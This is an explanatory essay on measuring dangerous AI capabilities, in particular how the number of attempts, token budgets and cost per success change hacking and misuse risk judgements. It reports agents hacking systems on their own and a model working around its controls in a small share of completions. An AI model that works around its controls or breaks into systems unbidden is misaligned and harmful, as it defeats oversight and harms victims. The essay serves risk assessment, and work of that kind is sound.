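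METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (κ = 0.6) | Logistic curve (slope 0.6) |
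|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 1% | 6.6 hours | 23 hours | 202 hours |

A business that needs 99% reliability could trust this agent only with tasks that take a person less than a minute. An attacker who can try a hundred times without penalty could use it on tasks that take a person most of a working day, or several weeks of full-time work if success rates follow the logistic curve. The 1% horizon is 458 times as long as the 99% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and about 27,000 times as long if it declines as Hamilton found.

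Newer models have much longer horizons, but the ratio between their 50% and 99% horizons need not shrink. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant failure rate and 2 minutes under a declining one. A model that can complete a week-long project may therefore still be too unreliable to trust with a short task.

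The ratio can also be expressed as a delay. If all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task that comes within the 1% horizon today will come within the 99% horizon about 32 months later under a constant failure rate, and about 53 months later under a declining one. Until then, an attacker who can try many times without penalty might be able to use agents for work that no careful business would give them. The existence of a delay is more certain than its length, since nobody has measured the 1% or 99% horizon.

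### Why the extremes are poorly measured

One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warns, in a note published by METR, that a 99% horizon can't be fitted without much larger and better benchmarks. It would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths because, by the rule of three, 300 successes without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

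Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, so results on the hardest tasks can shift the estimate for easier ones, and a model that improves at tasks it rarely completes may appear to get worse at the 80% level.

The existing data can't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 models, and each fitted seven better. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. This difference is larger than in the table because the two curves were fitted separately to the real data. Any smooth curve may also be wrong in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found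 that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Difficulty rose much more steadily outside that range. If a half-hour job is cut into short pieces, AI may therefore do each piece less reliably than a smooth curve would predict.

A 1% success rate across many tasks need not mean a 1% chance on each, which is a more serious problem for calculating an attacker's chances. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would raise its success rate from about half to at least two-thirds, and higher if it could eventually complete any of the tasks it always failed. METR currently runs each task six times, and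 six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that task.

At the 1% horizon the uncertainty is much larger, and a hundred tries could succeed on anywhere from 1% to 63% of tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain some of Hamilton's result. Ord had pointed out earlier that if each task has its own constant failure rate, the average rate over all tasks appears to decline. A κ below 1 therefore doesn't prove that agents get better at avoiding failure as they work.

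### Where hacking has pulled ahead

The inference also assumes that an agent's performance at ordinary work is a good guide to its performance at crime, which is doubtful because abilities differ so much between fields. According to the METR note, time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. An agent that keeps clicking the wrong button in a booking system may do very well at a command line, where much hacking happens.

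AISI's tests of self-contained hacking tasks show how large the difference can be. AISI reports the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. On that basis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The later models GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview did far better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

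The GPT-5.5 family succeeded in all five runs on fewer than half of Toloka's business tasks. Anyone who had used these results to judge GPT-5.5's hacking ability would have badly underestimated it. Six tasks are a small sample, though, and few people had attempted them, so the estimates of how long they take may be wrong.

One likely reason for the difference is that hacking tasks are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can recognise success, which is also where retries help an attacker most. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results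 useful. Failures at that kind of work are weak evidence that models would fail at crimes where success is obvious.

Unreliability at judgement-heavy work is reasonable evidence that a model would also struggle with crimes that need the same sort of judgement, such as those that involve choosing between research directions in a laboratory when nobody can quickly tell which is right. It is weaker evidence about crimes that don't need such judgement.

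### When low reliability does protect

Suppose an agent succeeds at some criminal task 1% of the time, and a business would never use it for anything comparable. How much it helps an attacker depends almost entirely on the circumstances.

| Attacker's situation | Chance of a usable success |
|---|---|
| 100 free, independent tries and a perfect check | 63% |
| Three tries | 3% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 4.8% |
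| 100 tries, but no way to tell which one worked | 1% |
| 100 tries at a task the agent either always or never solves | 1% |

The inference is sound in the last four rows. In the second row, the attacker runs out of tries. In the third, failures are visible and somebody acts on them, although an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to the next one. Detection also has to be fast. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the agents that broke into its systems in July.

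The attacker in the fourth row has about one good result among a hundred and must pick at random. A novice following laboratory advice is in a similar position, which improves sharply if an expert helps.

The last row covers tasks that are beyond the agent, and there is some evidence that these are common in office work. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that when GPT and Claude models fail a task they can sometimes pass, every failing run misses the same item in the same way about 74% of the time. Of the tasks that a model always failed, 93% to 99% stayed failed after an upgrade. More attempts or a newer model would have done little for a person who needed one of those tasks done. If hacking tasks behaved the same way, retries would be much less dangerous than the 63% suggests. But AISI saw Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 complete tasks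 that earlier models could not, so a risk assessor can't assume that a task one model never solved in a particular setup will stay unsolved with the next model or setup.

An assessor cannot tell which row applies from a low success rate at office work. The assessor has to find out how many tries the attacker gets, who would notice the failures, whether the attacker can recognise a success, and whether the agent ever succeeds at the task. Once the assessor knows these things, the office results add little.

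### From one success to practical danger

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a single success as proof of a practical threat. A report that an AI agent has broken into something shows its chance of success was above zero. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. If the success was the only one in a thousand attempts, the rate is probably nearer 0.1%, and an attacker with three tries would have about a 0.3% chance of succeeding. News reports rarely give the number of attempts. In their submission, Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about ordinary work, where one successful run "may reflect luck".

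Furze's *Rogue AI* relays two news reports from August 2026. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a man's personal AI agent hacked his gym, and the Financial Times reported that the security firm Dream had found evidence of the first observed fully autonomous cyberattack on a government. Both are worrying, and the gym case shows that an assistant bought for everyday chores can break into a system. But neither report gives the number of similar attempts that failed elsewhere. The attack on the government used up to eight agents in parallel over four days. They could have made a great many attempts in that time, so even a successful attack would not show that each attempt had a good chance of working.

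Evidence supports a claim of practical danger only if it resembles the attacker's real situation. The best hacking models now succeed on every attempt at some exercises, so luck doesn't explain the results, but those exercises had no defenders. The 2025 espionage campaign is stronger evidence in that respect, because the targets were real organisations and the number attacked is roughly known. A few breaches among about 30 organisations are enough to show a real danger from a skilled group with many possible victims. But the group's members checked Claude's results and made the key decisions, so the campaign is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the same model.

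## Which measure should a risk judgement use?

Testers of dangerous abilities have allowed very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list several examples from earlier hacking tests. In 2024, the British and American AI institutes scored OpenAI's o1 on the best of 10 attempts. In 2025, OpenAI used the best of 12 for its o3 model, and Anthropic used the best of 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task would score 40%, 46% and 79% by these three standards. A second model, whose chances also averaged 5% but followed the uneven Beta spread described earlier, would score 24%, 26% and 37%. A regulator who restricted models at 30% would restrict the second model only under the best-of-30 standard.

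### What recent tests count

Developers publish most of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The cards from September 2026 use several measures. One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides an attack on each flaw into 16 stages. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers made five attempts at each flaw and gave credit for every stage that any attempt reached. A single complete attack earned full marks for that flaw. This scoring is more generous than an ordinary best-of-5 score because it combines partial progress from different attempts. Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training.

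Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same 41 flaws but pools only three randomly chosen attempts, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly. Anthropic made ten runs at each flaw, half with a program that prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The card also reports the average progress per attempt, 11.8 of 16 stages, and the number of complete attacks, 222 in 410 runs. Those 222 successes could cover as few as 23 of the flaws or all 41, so the best-of-10 rate could be from 56% to 100%.

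The choice of measure matters less when a model nearly always succeeds. Anthropic gave its models five attempts at each of 50 exercises based on crashes in an old version of Firefox, without some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos 5.1 produced a full attack in 245 of the 250 runs, so its best-of-5 rate is at least 98% and its all-of-5 rate is at least 90%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 runs, so its best-of-5 rate could be anywhere from 54% to 100%, and its all-of-5 rate anywhere from 0% to 52%.

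OpenAI's card also uses two measures of resistance to attack. For jailbreaks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts, and plots the result against n. For prompt injections hidden in outside content, it reports the average share of queries resisted, which makes a large improvement look small. The average rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, but if every query carried the same independent risk, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries would fall from 98% to 19%.

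Testers also increasingly vary the budget. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, OpenAI plots success against the number of tokens the model wrote, and Anthropic gives results for limits of two and six hours. Single-attempt averages are still common. For example, AISI plotted Mythos Preview's average success rate on short hacking exercises at each level of difficulty.

### Thresholds with no number of attempts

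The choice of k can decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. OpenAI has set no danger line on this test. If the line were 60%, Sol would cross it only with four attempts, and if it were 90%, the same would be true of Astra. At 75%, Astra would be above the line and Sol below it with either number of attempts.

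OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging severe risks, gives two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. Read literally, they could cover a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries, which a test with ten attempts would almost certainly miss.

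OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level, partly because of tests that its experts supervised without giving the model any advice. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The tested version of the browser lacked some protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. An attack on the core of an operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reports how long these attacks took but gives no success rate.

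Irregular, an outside evaluator that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. If the question is only whether a model can do something, OpenAI was right to give its few successes more weight than the failures elsewhere, since one success proves the ability exists. But those successes are weak evidence of how often an attacker would get the same result.

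Some thresholds come from human scores. OpenAI, for example, compares its models' scores on 156 questions about laboratory mistakes with a threshold of 36.4%, the score of a strong performer among 12 biologists with PhDs. A model that answered 30% correctly would fall below this threshold on single answers, but it could score up to 51% if testers took the better of two answers, assuming every question was equally hard for it. The comparison is fair only if the model and the biologists get the same number of tries.

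The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the number of attempts open. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that bring out a model's best performance, such as changing the computing budget. These methods must match both what likely misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The institute's comparison of developers' practices includes flexible token limits in hacking tests and best-of-5 scores in tests of chemical, biological and similar risks.

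Matching testing to likely misusers means choosing k to fit the threat model. This is sensible, but it leaves the choice to the developer. The Code leans towards thorough testing, however. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of its safety chapter, signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer who stopped after a few low-effort attempts would presumably have to explain why more attempts would not have revealed anything serious.

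### Raising the limits or drawing the whole curve

Wei and colleagues want testers to keep raising the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving. Their experiment showed how cheaply an attacker can improve results, so if a tester stops early, the score mostly reflects the limits of the test. They also note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable changes to their models, and that a vetoed Californian bill would have covered some retrained versions. A developer who is expected to foresee retraining should certainly also foresee repeated attempts.

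They regard this as a minimum, because rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating it unchanged. They also want targets that an attacker can reset to be assessed separately from targets that remember failures, so they do not recommend a high k in every case.

However, results may never stop improving. With the Beta spread used earlier, a tester who stopped only when doubling the attempts added less than one percentage point to the success rate would need more than a million attempts at each task. Results can also seem to have stopped improving when they have not. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who raised the budget from 5 million to 10 million and then 20 million would have seen no complete attacks at any of these budgets, and might reasonably have given up.

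AISI publishes the success rate across a range of token budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, readers know that the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The choice of budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models from the past year, the trend in the length of hacking tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that relied on results from the smaller budget would expect slower progress and might prepare too late.

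AISI is also trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. That would help testers tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because the test ended too soon. This stopping rule is more practical than waiting for every score to level off, although a model could still solve its first very hard task just beyond the chosen budget.

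A curve is the best record of a test, but someone judging risk still has to choose a point on it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much a likely attacker would spend, which the curve doesn't show. AISI's curves also plot success against computing, but on a live network an attacker's repeated attempts may be noticed long before the attacker runs out of tokens.

### Choosing the point by price

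Irregular would start from what the attacker can afford. If a criminal group has $10,000 and each run costs $4, the relevant k is 2,500, and there is no need to settle whether 10 or 30 is the normal number. Measuring cost per success can also show a danger that is not visible in success rates. Irregular gives the example of a model whose only improvement is to cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000. The success rate might not change, but far more people could afford the attack.

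Irregular recommends adding a safety margin, because attackers may have better methods than the tester. It also recommends spending more on tests when the possible damage is greater. Some developers have begun to report the cost of a successful solution. OpenAI's card for Astra includes Irregular's estimate that a successful solution costs about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same price per token.

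Irregular limits its proposal to attackers who can retry freely against many systems, and excludes groups that may get only a few tries at one target. Even for ordinary criminals, the safety margin has to cover two opposite errors, because better attackers lower the real price of an attack and better defences raise it.

### Objections from product work and security practice

Brooker, who used dice to show how lenient best-of-k scores can be, wants testers to justify using best-of-k each time. Users don't excuse nine failures because the tenth attempt worked, and many jobs need several steps in a row to succeed.

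Brooker's warning was about products, but it also applies to risk tests. A tester who is free to choose k can often determine the verdict. A security company that wants attention has a reason to pick a large k, and a developer rushing to release a model has a reason to pick a small one. Both should have to say what kind of attacker would make that many attempts. Fixing k before seeing the results would also help.

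He makes an exception for best-of-k scores when tasks are simple, the check is reliable and no person is involved in each attempt. An automated attack on a copied program can meet the last two conditions, and sometimes all three. A large k also doesn't make every system look capable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every SRE-Bench task, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It solved 68.7% because it repeatedly failed many of the same tasks.

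Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that no success rate measures risk by itself. A risk assessment also has to estimate how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt it if it saves money, lets them attack more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

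Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write convincing emails cheaply. A separate industry count rose until March 2023 and then fell sharply. The group behind it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the criminals. Scammers may even prefer clumsy messages, because only the most gullible people reply to them. In that case, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong thing, whatever the value of k.

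They draw a similar lesson from image recognition. A 2013 paper on fooling image classifiers has more than 18,000 citations, but they found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using its sophisticated methods to do harm.

This is a strong objection to treating a test score as a forecast of attacks. It's less helpful to a developer who has to decide before release, because evidence of adoption arrives afterwards. Slow adoption in 2023 was also a poor guide to later years, since the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. But those attacks mostly relied on cheap models, so a test of whether the strongest model could break into a browser would not have predicted them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures to tests, so they and Irregular partly agree despite their different starting points.

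### How many tries, and how much caution?

Specifying the attacker resolves much of the dispute. Wei and colleagues use one attempt for live targets where a failed attempt affects later ones, and Irregular disregards cost for the same kind of target. Brooker accepts repeated attempts when a machine can check them, and none of the three favours a single k for every purpose.

Part of the remaining difficulty is that nobody has good figures for how many attempts a real attacker gets. In an earlier example, an attacker's chance of success was 84% if 1% of failures ended the campaign and 21% if 20% did. That difference could easily change a release decision. Money would be better spent on tests with defenders and on records of real attacks than on more attempts against an undefended copy, which would not reduce this uncertainty.

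People also disagree about what to do while the answer is uncertain. On 7 August 2026, after only a few days of striking test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that the model had. Anthropic also moved towards caution after the summer's incidents, raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

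In an earlier example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab sorted 18 models into green, yellow and red zones. The lab could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, but it concluded that none had crossed the yellow line for hacking.

A rule based on what testers can't rule out is weak because it depends on how thoroughly they tested. It can trigger for a harmless model that nobody has tested properly. With a large k, it will trigger for almost any model, because few testers will run enough attempts to prevent this. As calculated earlier, showing that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 10% chance of success takes about 28,000 failed attempts at the same task.

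It is clearer to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting the model is the better choice when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which is the same as

P > C / (C + L).

If a wrong release would be 99 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the company should restrict the model whenever P is above 1%. If it would be only four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%. Two people can therefore agree on the test results and on P but disagree about the release because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

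On this approach, the tester should estimate the danger from a realistic attacker and build caution only into L and C. Otherwise people can add caution several times without anyone noticing. For example, one person might pick a k ten times too high, another might add a tenfold margin for falling prices, and a third might set a low threshold to be safe. Each step may be defensible, but nobody reading the verdict can tell how much of it comes from the evidence.

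### What a false alarm costs

Restricting a safe model harms defenders, among others. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would have access for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that wider defensive access would follow. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, will block some harmless requests. It chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because the newer model is better at hacking. The filters also stop people from searching compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, although some people have innocent reasons for doing it.

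Restrictions can also make later risk judgements worse by hindering independent tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes problems outside testers had with an earlier model. When its safeguards flagged a question, the older Opus 4.8 sometimes answered instead, and testers had to search a separate log to see when this had happened. Through the interface that most of them used, the model refused unless they had set up a fallback. They could not test the less restricted Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

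Another concern is credibility, because people who come to see warnings as marketing may ignore one that matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched, performed about as well on a range of hacking tests. Both models could be dangerous, so that comparison doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

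Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive work these restrictions prevent, so C is still mostly a guess. It is easier to judge whether a release decision can be reversed. A company can loosen a hosted model's filter or admit more testers within days, so excess caution is fairly easy to correct, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The case for erring towards caution is therefore much stronger when a developer plans to publish the weights. Testers should then assume that attackers will make more attempts, can retrain the model and won't face account bans.

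### Matching the measure to the threat

For indiscriminate cybercrime, the best main measure is cost per success, together with the number of targets an attacker could reach. Testers have measured these costs directly, and the attacks of autumn 2026 show that criminals make automated attempts against many organisations. Assessors still have to judge how much to allow for real defences.

Assessing the risk of a targeted intrusion requires the two tests described earlier, one on a copy of the target and one against an active defender. The limit of one to three attempts in the second test is a judgement, because the few published tests with defenders are too small or too artificial to base it on.

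For biological misuse, the most useful measure is the share of people who complete the physical work in a realistic time, with and without AI. A model's best plan out of a hundred is a poor substitute when the user can't tell which plan is best. The largest trial supports using completion rates for novices, but applying its numbers to 2026 models or trained scientists takes judgement.

Tests of a model's refusals in biology also need a different measure, the chance of getting many harmful answers rather than one. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one of its safeguards because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Suppose 5% of requests get through and each blocked request has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. A person then has an 84% chance of getting one answer before being banned, but a 3% chance of getting 20. Someone who can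 open new accounts and keep the earlier answers would need about five accounts on average to get all 20, so the protection depends heavily on identity checks.

A risk judgement about rare harmful behaviour in deployment should use the rate per run multiplied by the expected number of runs. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around its controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions, usually to finish a user's task. At a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases daily, not counting any cases the monitoring missed.

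The evidence is best for productive use, because testers can repeat ordinary tasks many times and see whether the results are correct. The right measure depends on who or what checks the work.

| Threat model or use | Main measure | Report alongside it | Rests on evidence | Rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate cybercrime | Expected cost per success | Success rate at several budgets, and number of reachable targets | Measured costs and reports of real attacks | Margin for better attackers and real defences |
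| Targeted intrusion | Success within one to three attempts against an active defender | Best-of-k rate on a copy, and alerts per run | Small tests with defenders | Number of live attempts, and how closely the copy matches the target |
| Biological misuse | Share of people who complete the work, with and without AI | Time, materials, users' skill, and chance of getting many harmful answers before a ban | Trials with novices and 2025 models | Effect of newer models, and help to trained scientists |
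| Rare harmful behaviour in deployment | Rate per run × expected number of runs | Upper confidence limit, and chance of at least one case | Monitoring and large tests | Harm that monitors miss, and rates in new kinds of use |
| Productive use with supervision | Single-attempt success rate | Time spent checking | Repeated tests on ordinary tasks | How closely the tests match the job |
| Productive use without supervision | All-of-k success rate | Cost of each failure | Repeated tests on ordinary tasks | Acceptable failure rate |
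| Productive use with a reliable automatic check | Best-of-k success rate | Cost per success, and the check's error rate | Results in coding and mathematics | Whether the check covers everything that matters |
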